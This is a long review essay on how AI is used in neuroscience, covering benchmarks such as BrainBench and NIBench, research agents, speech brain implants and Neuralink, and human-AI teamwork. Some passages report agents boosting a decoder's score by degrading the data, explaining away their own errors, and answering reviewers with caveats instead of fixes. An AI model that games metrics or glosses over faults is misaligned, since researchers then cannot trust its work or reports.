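A test called BrainBench gave an early sign that language models could help with more than analysis. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, asked models and neuroscientists to pick the original from two versions of a recent abstract from *The Journal of Neuroscience*. In the other version, a neuroscientist had changed the result so that the abstract still read sensibly. The test had 200 such pairs.

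The models didn't answer in words. For each version, the researchers calculated the perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*]

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. A model that gave every word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a probability of one quarter would give a perplexity of 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

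The models averaged 81.4 per cent and the 171 human experts 63.4 per cent; guessing would score 50. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. Models with 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, did about as well as much larger ones. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods too.

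*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order, where each result comes before its method, also excelled at BrainBench. The finding doesn't prove that the patterns these models learn are shallow, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a model follows a scientific argument as a reader would.

Even a perfect score on BrainBench would fall well short of discovery. By the time a model saw an abstract, somebody had chosen the question, designed the experiment, collected the data and reduced the possible outcomes to two. The scoring also favours results that the existing literature makes likely, but many valuable results contradict that literature. For example, a model trained on the older papers about the fly's Ir94e neurons would probably have rejected an abstract reporting that these neurons suppress feeding. BrainBench-style predictions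 could still help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first.

### Agents with other people's data

*Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026), an essay written with the Amaranth Foundation, describes AI neuroscientists as agents that read the literature, form hypotheses, write analysis code and design experiments. Mineault cites one agent that had already reached the state of the art in predicting neural activity by repeatedly testing and improving its own work. But he says that current agents have limited autonomy, and that coding agents improved so fast because programs are easy to test, while ideas about the brain are harder to test. He proposes moving as much of neuroscience as possible "from the world of atoms to the world of bits", into digital twins and atlases such as FlyWire that agents can query at will, and checking the results with experiments on real subjects.

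That requires compatible data. Laboratories record brain activity in different ways and save it in different formats. One essay in The Transmitter's 2026 series *AI in neuroscience* argues that AI can't do the slow work of agreeing on standards. It might do the tedious work of converting old datasets one at a time. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the raw data, code and paper from each of eight mouse studies and asked them to convert the recordings into a common format for training a decoder.

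All 48 runs produced usable files and a working decoder, but only 11 passed every check against a solution that the researchers had written by hand. Some failures were harmless, such as giving a time in seconds instead of minutes. In a more worrying case, the agent averaged the activity over such long intervals that much of the neural dynamics disappeared. The decoder's score went up, so anyone who relied on it would have preferred the damaged dataset.

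Two human experts also rated 1,236 individual decisions, about 26 per run, and the first found fault with 13 per cent. If mistakes were independent, the chance of a faultless run would be 0.87²⁶, or about 3 per cent. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably higher, but an agent that is usually right at each step can still make a mistake in most runs. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 91 per cent faultless decisions with a better prompt. By the same arithmetic, an even chance of a faultless run requires about 97 per cent.

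Using a second agent to check the first did not solve the problem. Without the handwritten solution for comparison, the two agents that Zhang and Branson tried as judges caught 28 and 56 per cent of the mistakes, and about two-thirds of their alarms were false. The second human expert caught only 60 per cent of what the first had flagged, so some of the "mistakes" must be matters of opinion. But scientists still have to read the code before they can trust a converted dataset.

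### Watching flies walk

Agents do best when they have a score to improve. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis of a fly experiment into seven stages. In the experiment, researchers use optogenetics to alter the activity of chosen neurons and film the flies to see whether they walk differently. Writing the software for one stage takes an expert hours to months.

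Keypoint tracking requires a program to find 21 points on each fly's body. Agents had labelled examples and a measure of error for this stage, and they improved steadily, sometimes matching or beating the scientists' own software. Body tracking, following each fly through the video without confusing it with its neighbours, came with no labels or score, and agents failed at it in all 12 attempts. They looked at pictures of their output, as a scientist would, but usually missed the errors or explained them away. One agent submitted a tracker that placed every marker to one side of the fly. In four of the eight trials in which an agent made several versions, the final version was worse than the first.

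None of the 12 attempts at the whole pipeline succeeded. Between them, the agents identified 1 of 48 cases in which altering the neurons had changed the flies' walking. They failed partly because errors carried over from earlier stages. When Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct results for every stage before the final statistics, agents got the statistics right in three of six attempts. In the full pipeline, agents also did worse on stages they could handle separately, and some submitted files in the wrong format. In two trials, an agent trying to stop another program shut itself down by mistake.

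These agents ran on models from early 2026, and later ones have largely closed the gap in routine work. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 56 tasks with brain scans. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with a written protocol naming the tools, steps and settings, and 0.949 when it had to work out the procedure itself. The best score from a freely downloadable model fell from 0.845 with a protocol to 0.658 without one, so a laboratory that can't send patient data to an outside company has considerably weaker help. Some developers build systems specifically for neuroscience, such as *NS-Copilot* (2026), in which several agents choose and run specialised models for recordings from the scalp or from single neurons. When agents wrote up lessons from half of the *NIBench* tasks, they improved on those tasks by 0.07 to 0.25, but the lessons helped less on the other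 half, where the change ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 0.13.

### The right numbers and the wrong conclusion

Zhong and colleagues also tested scientific judgement. They took 36 claims from three studies of Alzheimer's disease and gave agents the unfiltered records of 5,029 people. For each claim, the agent had to choose the participants, run an analysis, and decide whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each judged every claim three times. Their code reproduced the numbers they reported in every run, yet each model's judgements matched the experts' conclusions in only 79 of 108 cases, or 73 per cent. Without any data, relying only on their training, Opus 5.5 had matched the experts 59 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41 per cent.

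The two models made different kinds of mistake. In one case, 6 of 36 people with signs of two Alzheimer's proteins, amyloid and tau, had developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 people without them. The rate was nearly thirty times higher in the first group, but Astra called the claim undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases. Opus judged this claim correctly and more often made the opposite mistake. It accepted a link that held up in only 68 per cent of random resamplings of the participants, in one run because 94 per cent of its own analyses agreed. Those analyses all used the same people, so their agreement was weak evidence that the link would appear in others.

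Human experts also disagree about brain scans, and independent teams have drawn different conclusions from the same dataset. The models' 27 per cent is therefore how often they disagreed with one careful set of answers, and some of those disagreements may be defensible. Still, a laboratory that let an agent draw conclusions unsupervised would have to expect many errors that rerunning the code would not reveal.

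### Two rejected papers

All of these tests used questions that somebody had already answered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something closer to a real project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one question per agent, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tables of data could detect data unlike its training data. Neither question is in neuroscience, but if anything they should suit agents better, since every experiment runs on a computer.

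Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in the software running the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

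The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on data they had picked or made up themselves. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both had more than half of their budget for the model left at the end. As instructed, they asked other AI systems for reviews, and those systems raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiment.

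Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and got similar failures, which makes a fault in the set-up a less likely cause. Newer models may well do better. In neuroscience, though, the habit of abandoning a good idea after a weak test would be more wasteful, because the test might have taken months of work and several animals.

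### A ten-year project with three years of analysis

Suppose agents overcome all of this and make analysis ten times faster with no loss of quality. Amdahl's law, which limited what Licklider could gain from a faster clerk, gives the speed-up of a whole project as 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of time spent on analysis and *s* is how many times faster the analysis becomes. If a ten-year project includes three years of analysis, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37. The analysis shrinks from three years to 0.3, and the project takes 7.3 years. An infinitely fast agent would save only another 0.3 years. If a person spends six months checking the work of the ten-times-faster agent, the project takes 7.8 years and the speed-up falls to 1.28.

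A tenfold acceleration would cut the project to one year, so the other seven years of work must get faster too. The table breaks down those seven years for a hypothetical mouse study and shows how better experiments and some automation might shorten them.

| Step | Now | Analysis ten times faster | Better design and robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and approval | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
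| Surgery and training | 2 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Recording and imaging | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Analysis | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Total | 10 years | 7.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Speed-up | – | 1.37 | 2.1 |

Halving the time for recording and imaging saves two years, nearly as much as making the analysis ten times faster. That agrees with the finding that a lack of experimental data is what limits emulation.

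The formula describes how long one project takes, but a field can also advance by running more projects at once or choosing better ones. Suppose half of all projects lead nowhere, and AI could screen out half of those before they began. The share that succeed would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, so the same laboratories would produce a third more results, about as much as they would gain from the faster analysis. Amodei reasons similarly when he says that most major discoveries don't depend on one another and that researchers could pursue many in parallel. But ten times as many projects need far more microscopes, animals and technicians, which cost money even if AI plans the work well. Parallel work also does little for emulation, where researchers need to find out what a fly model requires before they can plan a mouse model.

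### Steps that wait for animals and patients

AI has already shortened one slow step by reducing how much data a laboratory needs, as the shared core did for models of mouse visual cortex. Researchers can also experiment on a digital twin, which Tolias describes in *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, to choose images for a short recording session. Twins will help least with the most novel experiments, which their training data don't cover.

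An AI agent could choose the most informative measurements and schedule them well, but a person or machine would still have to make them. Edward Boyden, who helped invent optogenetics and expansion microscopy, and the neuroscientist Konrad Körding want to model the whole brain of the worm. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), they expect this to require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, and data from many animals. A laboratory also has to record from a living worm before it can preserve the tissue and map its molecules.

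A surgical robot might implant electrodes faster and more consistently than a person, and automated cages can train many mice at once, day and night. But each mouse still needs time to heal. If the experiment uses a virus to carry a new gene into neurons, the cells often need weeks to make enough of the protein it encodes. Each mouse also learns a task at its own pace, though a program that adjusts the difficulty for each animal might shorten the training somewhat. Automation would therefore let a laboratory study far more animals in the same number of months, but each animal would still take almost as long.

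The speed of the microscope limits imaging. An agent could save time by choosing which tissue to image, except when the goal is a complete connectome, which requires imaging all of it. A larger gain would have to come from a better instrument or a new chemical method. The case for a virtual biologist is strongest here, because one good idea could speed up every later experiment, as expansion microscopy may do for brain mapping. However, none of the agents in these tests invented a new measurement method.

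With trials on people, much depends on how well the treatment works. For a trial comparing two equal groups, a common rule of thumb puts the number of people needed in each at

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the benefit divided by the normal spread of scores. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a drug that raised IQ by 3 points (*d* = 0.2) would need about 400 people per group, while one that raised it by 12 points (*d* = 0.8) would need only 25. This supports Amodei when he blames much of the slowness of trials on treatments that barely work. He points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI found much stronger treatments, the trials would get smaller without any change in the rules.

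Even when an enhancement has a larger effect, researchers still have to wait for side effects that take years to appear. Agents could draft the applications for approval and check incoming data for signs of harm, but regulators and ethics committees decide how much evidence they require before healthy people may take a risk. They can approve a brain implant after a year or two of good results, but they will have to keep monitoring its users for ten years to find out whether it works for that long.

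## Brain implants that restore speech, and plans for healthy users

Speech implants are the clearest example of AI helping to turn neuroscience into something a person uses every day. One man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, has used an implant for nearly two years to talk to his family and keep a full-time job. Several companies also want to connect healthy people's brains to computers. That is much harder to justify, because healthy people already talk faster than anyone has with a speech implant in the published trials.

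### From electrode to sentence

The best-documented system comes from an American trial called BrainGate2. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it works. ALS had left the participant unable to speak intelligibly, but the neurons that used to move his lips, tongue and larynx still fire when he tries to talk. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in this part of his brain, the speech motor cortex. The system turns the signals into words in four steps:

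1. Each electrode measures the voltage 30,000 times a second. Software counts a spike whenever the voltage drops below a threshold, and also measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies typical of spikes. With 256 electrodes, that gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. The decoder, a neural network, takes in these numbers. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, one for silence and one for "no new sound".
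3. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words searches for the sentences that best fit both the phonemes and ordinary English. A larger language model then re-ranks the best candidates.
4. The words appear on a screen as the man tries to say them. A synthetic voice, which imitates his voice before ALS, can read the finished sentence aloud.

Training the decoder is difficult because the man can't speak clearly, so the researchers know which sentence they asked him to say but not exactly when he is producing each sound. Their training method therefore accepts any timing that gives the right phonemes in the right order. For the word "cat", the decoder can hold the vowel for two steps or five. The method comes from ordinary speech recognition, as do many other techniques in these systems.

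The signals also drift from day to day. The software keeps retraining the decoder in the background on sentences the man has marked as correct, so he needs at most 20 practice sentences in the morning.

### Pills and bills

Suppose the man tries to say "I need to take my pills". The sounds *p* and *b* use the same lip movement, and Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, found that their decoder tended to confuse sounds that people articulate in similar ways. Say the decoder gives *b* a probability of 0.6 and *p* a probability of 0.4. By itself it would choose "bills". But suppose that after "I need to take my", the language model gives "pills" a probability of 0.02 and "bills" only 0.0005. The system multiplies the two probabilities for each word:

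pills: 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008

bills: 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003

"Pills" wins by about 27 to 1, and the language model has corrected the decoder's mistake.

The same error can occur if the man is getting ready to see his accountant and means "bills". This time the decoder correctly favours *b*, giving it a probability of 0.9 and *p* 0.1. The scores are 0.00045 for "bills" and 0.002 for "pills", so the screen shows "pills" again. With these invented numbers, the decoder would have to give *b* a probability of more than about 97.6 per cent for the screen to show "bills". A listener would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because the sentence makes sense.

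Accuracy in real systems also depends heavily on the language model. In the 2023 trial, the decoder got about a fifth of the phonemes wrong with both the 50-word and the 125,000-word vocabulary, but the word error rate was 9.1 per cent with the smaller vocabulary and 23.8 per cent with the larger. When the team reprocessed the large-vocabulary recordings with a better language model, the word error rate fell to 17.4 per cent without any change to the electrodes or the decoder.

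Some of the decoding mistakes in Card and colleagues' trial are easy to spot, such as a request for "premium waters for the anna doll", but others read like normal English. The participant rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct", and only he could say which part was wrong.

### From fifty words to a full-time job

The first participant in a trial at the University of California, San Francisco, was a man in his late thirties who had had a stroke more than 15 years earlier. He communicated by poking letters on a screen with a pointer attached to a baseball cap. UCSF (2021) reported that he and the researchers had put together a list of 50 words, including "water" and "family", that a computer could recognise from his brain activity.

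Two years later, a woman with ALS in a study by Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. According to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, another woman, whose limbs and voice were severely paralyzed, reached a median of 78 words a minute, with a quarter of the words wrong. Her system also animated a face on a screen.

Accuracy improved sharply in Card and colleagues' later study of a man who received his implant in the summer of 2023, first reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024). According to the summary in *A Lost Voice Regained*, the system got 90.2 per cent of words right after two hours of training data and eventually 97.5 per cent, at 31.6 words a minute.

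| Year published | Participant | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Woman with ALS (Willett and colleagues) | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Person with severe limb and vocal paralysis | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | Man with ALS | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man, mouthing silently (Card and colleagues) | 49.7 | 3.5% |

AI explains only part of the fall in error rate from 23.8 to 2.5 per cent. The woman had 256 electrodes, as the man did, but half were in an area that carried almost no information about speech. Willett and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of useful electrodes multiplies the error rate by 0.57, which would have brought 23.8 per cent down to about 13.6. The rest must come from some mixture of better software, the man's slower pace and differences between the two people. Still, software explains a good deal, and developers can improve it without another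 operation. Replacing the decoder with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, later brought the man's accuracy to 99.2 per cent on prompted sentences.

In Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who was not involved in the research, said of the earlier error rate of under 3 per cent, "We can basically call it perfect." Everyday conversation has gone less smoothly. Card and colleagues report that the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53.3 per cent of them completely correct at first, corrected another 12.9 per cent himself, called 26.1 per cent mostly correct, and rejected the rest, about 14,000 sentences.

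His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would have to be about 94 per cent for 53.3 per cent of the sentences to be perfect. At 99.2 per cent, roughly 92 per cent of them would have been perfect. The calculation is crude because errors cluster, and the man judged strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake. But prompted sentences clearly make the system look better than it is in conversation, where people get tired, change the subject and run several sentences together.

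Even so, he chose the implant over every other method available to him. He could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and communicate at 6.8 words a minute through trained interpreters who understood his speech. The implant made him more than eight times as fast. His carers need about 20 minutes to connect it each day, after which he has used it for up to 19 hours without their help.

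### A faster voice and a quieter one

Text systems pause at the end of each sentence while the language model selects the final wording. In Card and colleagues' trial, the median delay was 1.8 seconds, and over five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. In 2025 researchers showed that an implant could produce a voice directly. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a system that turns brain signals into sound in under 10 milliseconds. Users hear themselves as they speak and can adjust, and the voice follows their intended pace and intonation. But a system that fast can't revise the beginning of a sentence once it reaches the end, so it loses much of the correction that makes text systems accurate.

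All of these implants require the user to try to speak, which is tiring for people whose muscles barely respond. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether imagining the words would be enough. In four participants, imagined words produced patterns in the motor cortex that were similar to those of attempted words but weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder worked in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the three also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26 and 54 per cent.

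In the same study, implants picked up words that users never meant to say. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, and a decoder detected increasing numbers in their brain activity. But when participants thought about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and nobody has yet decoded a train of thought this way.

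Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. Attempted speech carries an extra signal of the intention to move that imagined speech lacks. The team trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. In offline tests, it ignored them almost completely and decoded attempted speech as well as before. For implants that run on imagined speech, the team tried a password that the user says in her head to unlock the system. In one participant, the system was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had said it.

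### Neuralink's 75 words a minute

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has a more practical device than those used in the academic trials. The BrainGate2 participant has wires passing through his skin to a cart of computers. Neuralink's implant is the size of a coin, sits under the scalp and sends its data by Bluetooth. It has 1,024 electrodes on thin threads. Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes the second participant in the company's speech trial, Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS who received his implant in January 2026. Engineers calibrated his decoder as he first said sentences aloud as well as he could, then mouthed them, and finally imagined them without moving.

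In autumn 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent in the first week of use. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the figures in *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, and described them as an early result from a single person. The claim is believable because the 2023 trials had already reached similar speeds, but it has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't clear whether the error rate counts words or letters, or whether the participant was copying prompted sentences. If it counts words, this is the best combination of speed and accuracy so far, though by the same crude arithmetic as before, nearly half of all 10.7-word sentences would contain a mistake.

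Engineers also spent 72 hours at a participant's home connecting the implant to other software. He could then call his wife on an iPhone in a synthetic voice, or think "Hey, Neuralink" and describe a task for Grok, the AI agent from Musk's AI company, to carry out on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these functions are prototypes tried with one participant, and Neuralink has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

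An earlier user, Brad Smith, already had Grok suggest replies in conversation, and a copy of his old voice read them aloud. R&D World's *Neuralink brain implant enables ALS patient speak again* reports that Grok once suggested he recommend "a bouquet of carrots" as a present for a horse lover. Smith said the suggestions kept him in the conversation, which may well be worth an occasional odd reply. But the idea of carrots came from Grok, whereas a language model that chooses between "pills" and "bills" is at least interpreting the user's brain signals. With an agent, the user also gives the software some control over actions.

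### What a healthy user would gain

The implant in the BrainGate2 trial let an ALS patient communicate at 56 words a minute, up from under 7. A healthy person, who speaks at about 160 words a minute, would be slower with the same implant. Speech decoders read the motor cortex, near the end of the process that turns an idea into words, so they pick up instructions that a healthy person's mouth can already carry out. An implant might offer healthy people the small benefit of dictating silently in places like a crowded train, but they would need brain surgery to get it.

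Even for some patients, an implant may not outperform a non-surgical device. Card and colleagues compared the man's brain-controlled cursor with a camera that tracked his eyes. The cursor was much better with small targets, but the camera was faster with large ones.

In October 2026, Musk claimed that the implant's output will "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). The article stresses that the device still lacks scientific or regulatory certification.

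Merge Labs aims more directly at healthy users. It raised $252 million in a seed round in January 2026. Its founders include the neurotechnology researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is involved in a personal capacity. OpenAI also invested. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) anticipates a way for "anyone to seamlessly interact with AI" at much higher bandwidth than today's interfaces allow.

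Merge plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue, and to send and receive signals by ultrasound, which can travel deep into tissue. One way would be to give neurons a gene for a protein that changes how they reflect ultrasound when they are active. Ultrasound can also track blood flow without any added molecule, but blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds. At 75 words a minute, a speaker produces about five phonemes a second, so the signal would blur twenty or more of them together. A fast molecular sensor would avoid this blurring, but somebody would have to get it safely into the neurons of healthy people, perhaps with a virus, and it might be impossible to remove.

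OpenAI gives AI two roles. The first is to speed up research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. The two companies plan to work together on scientific foundation models, presumably including some that predict brain activity, but the research would still face the usual delays of animal experiments and clinical trials. The second role is to interpret the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". AI can already do this in speech decoders that use electrodes inside the motor cortex, but no one has shown that it works at a similar speed with ultrasound and molecular sensors in a person.

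Better interpretation can only partly make up for a poor signal. If the decoder in the earlier example had given *b* and *p* almost equal probabilities, the language model alone would have determined the choice. As the signal gets weaker, the output depends more on what people usually say and less on what the user wants to say. A noisy interface with an excellent language model could therefore seem to work very well while losing much of what its user intended.

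### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument for giving implants to healthy people is that fingers are too slow. In 2018 he said that people have a "bandwidth problem" and need a faster link to the brain to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think he has misdiagnosed the problem. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. With five letters to a word, Neuralink's claimed speed comes to

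75 ÷ 60 × 5 × 1 ≈ 6.3 bits per second.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate2 implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's claim | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for its speech trial | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The goal of 140 words a minute comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an enthusiastic account of Neuralink's progress. At that speed, a paralysed person could hold a normal conversation, but a healthy user would still be a little slower than when speaking aloud.

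Zheng and Meister's best evidence that slow muscles don't explain these figures comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before he began to solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. If his fingers had limited his speed, he should have needed far less time to study the cube than to solve it, but the two took about equally long. Memory champions and video-game players also process about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate, and that he could use a telephone instead.

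Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Their table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in a comparison of 17 languages. The speech estimate is higher mostly because it makes less allowance for how predictable language is, and the same method would raise the implant's score too. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the ceiling at under 50 bits a second. He works for Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, so he has good reason to prefer a high number. Even if he is right, a perfect implant would be about five times as fast as a good typist and barely faster than talking.

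Implant makers sometimes advertise much higher data rates. In tests before its human trials, Paradromics measured more than 200 bits a second through its device, about five times the rate it gives for transcribed speech. That figure is the device's capacity, and speech doesn't use all of it. The spare capacity is still useful, since more electrodes reduce errors. It may also help with movement. In another article, Paradromics estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits a second, so a paralysed person who wants to move a robotic arm naturally may need a far higher rate than a typist does.

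Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that a decoded word becomes the user's statement only once she has recognised and approved it. At 75 words a minute, a decoder produces a 10.7-word sentence in 8.6 seconds. If the user takes two seconds to read and approve each sentence, her real speed falls to 61 words a minute. A decoder four times as fast would raise this to only 155, and even an instantaneous one would raise it to only about 320, because she would still need two seconds per sentence. She could skip the checking, but then the language model could produce statements on her behalf that she never noticed.

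### Could richer input or linked brains escape the limit?

The ten bits measure a person's output, so advocates can answer that an implant might still improve input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones of one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second, of which the brain uses very few. Their figure supports Bostrom's objection that the brain is not short of input. They also note that retinal implants fed camera images into the eyes of blind people for decades, but everyone who received one remained legally blind. They suggest that a computer describing the scene in words would help more.

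Jiang thinks that well-timed stimulation could speed up learning by guiding changes in the brain while a person practises. That would be an enhancement even if the person's bit rate stayed the same, because someone who learns faster makes better choices. He doubts that anyone could upload a skill outright. A pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and years of practice, and would be of little use to someone with different hands. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

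A more radical reply is to connect brains to each other. The two halves of a brain exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a cortical neuron carries about 10 bits a second, so the connection could carry about two billion bits a second. The slow pace of behaviour evidently doesn't limit how fast parts of a brain can communicate. If two people had a similar link, they might share a half-formed idea without putting it into words, and perhaps think about problems that neither could manage alone.

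This argument gets around the ten-bit limit, but it is very far from a design. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 of those fibres, and a link would have to write signals as well as read them. The two halves of a brain also learn each other's signals as they develop, whereas two adults would have no common code. An AI translator would need examples of the same thought in both brains, which nobody knows how to collect. Even with a working link, each person would still speak and type at about ten bits a second, so the gain would have to come from better ideas rather than faster output.

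In the meantime, a few bits can accomplish a lot, because a short command can set a capable AI agent to work for hours. That makes Grok very useful to a man who cannot move or speak, but most people can give the same command aloud.

### Too few patients to know the risk

Tesla North counted 21 Neuralink users in January 2026. Including academic trials and other companies, the number of people who have ever had an implant that decodes their intentions is probably in the low hundreds at most. All the participants in the speech trials described here had serious disabilities.

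Putting electrodes into the brain can cause bleeding, infection or seizures, and a later repair may require another operation. Devices also fail. Neuralink's first participant lost usable signals from about 85 per cent of his electrode threads within a month of surgery. The company blamed normal brain movement and now places the threads deeper. A competitor, Synchron, inserts its device through a vein in the neck, which avoids opening the skull, but the device has only 16 electrodes.

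Small trials say little about rare harms. If *n* people have an operation and none of them suffers a given complication, the true risk could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 21 people, that is 14 per cent. To show that the risk is below one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 operations without a single case. Someone who communicates at 6 words a minute can reasonably accept a poorly known risk. A healthy person would be accepting it for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated.

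The best argument for allowing implants in healthy people is that adults may take risks with their own bodies. People climb mountains and have cosmetic surgery, and a regulator who forbids implants to everyone who isn't ill is overriding their judgement. This argument seems strong for well-tested devices but is weaker for the first few hundred healthy users, who can't give properly informed consent to a risk that nobody has measured. Medical trials may reduce this problem as evidence accumulates, though some results from people with ALS won't apply to healthy brains.

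People would also be less free to refuse implants if they worked well. Employers might prefer applicants who have one, or an army might expect its pilots to get one, and people who refused would fall behind. If only the rich could afford an effective implant, it would add to the advantages they already have. These worries are not urgent while a phone does the job better than an implant, but they would matter if implants could speed up learning.

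Privacy is already a concern. The BrainGate2 participant can switch on a mode that stops all recording, and he has used it. A commercial user would have to trust the company to offer such a mode and to honour it. Stored brain data helps improve the decoder, so the company has a reason to keep as much as it can. Neuralink connects its implant to the AI agent of another Musk company, and OpenAI has invested in a brain-interface company that its own chief executive co-founded. A company that supplied both the interface and the AI could learn what users were about to say. It could also nudge them towards particular words or products, which they might find hard to distinguish from decoding errors.

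An implant can also outlast the company that made it. The major makers of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. A healthy person who bought a first-generation brain implant would face the same risk, and would probably want a newer model within a few years, which would require another operation.

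## Whether AI amplifies people or replaces them

Programmers, doctors and scientists already work with AI through ordinary screens, without implants, much as Licklider and Engelbart imagined, so researchers can study them to test whether AI amplifies people. On average, people do better with AI than without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

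### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans and gets 70 right. An AI system gets 80 of the same scans right, and the radiologist gets 78 right when she can see the system's answers. She does much better with the AI, but the two together do worse than the AI alone. A hospital should buy the system if a doctor must sign every report, but if the system could work alone, keeping her involved would mean two fewer correct diagnoses.

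*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person working with AI outperforms the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A radiologist who performs better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone, has augmentation without synergy.

If she sees the AI's answer each time and either accepts it or overrules it, the team's score is

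team = AI alone + rescues − spoils.

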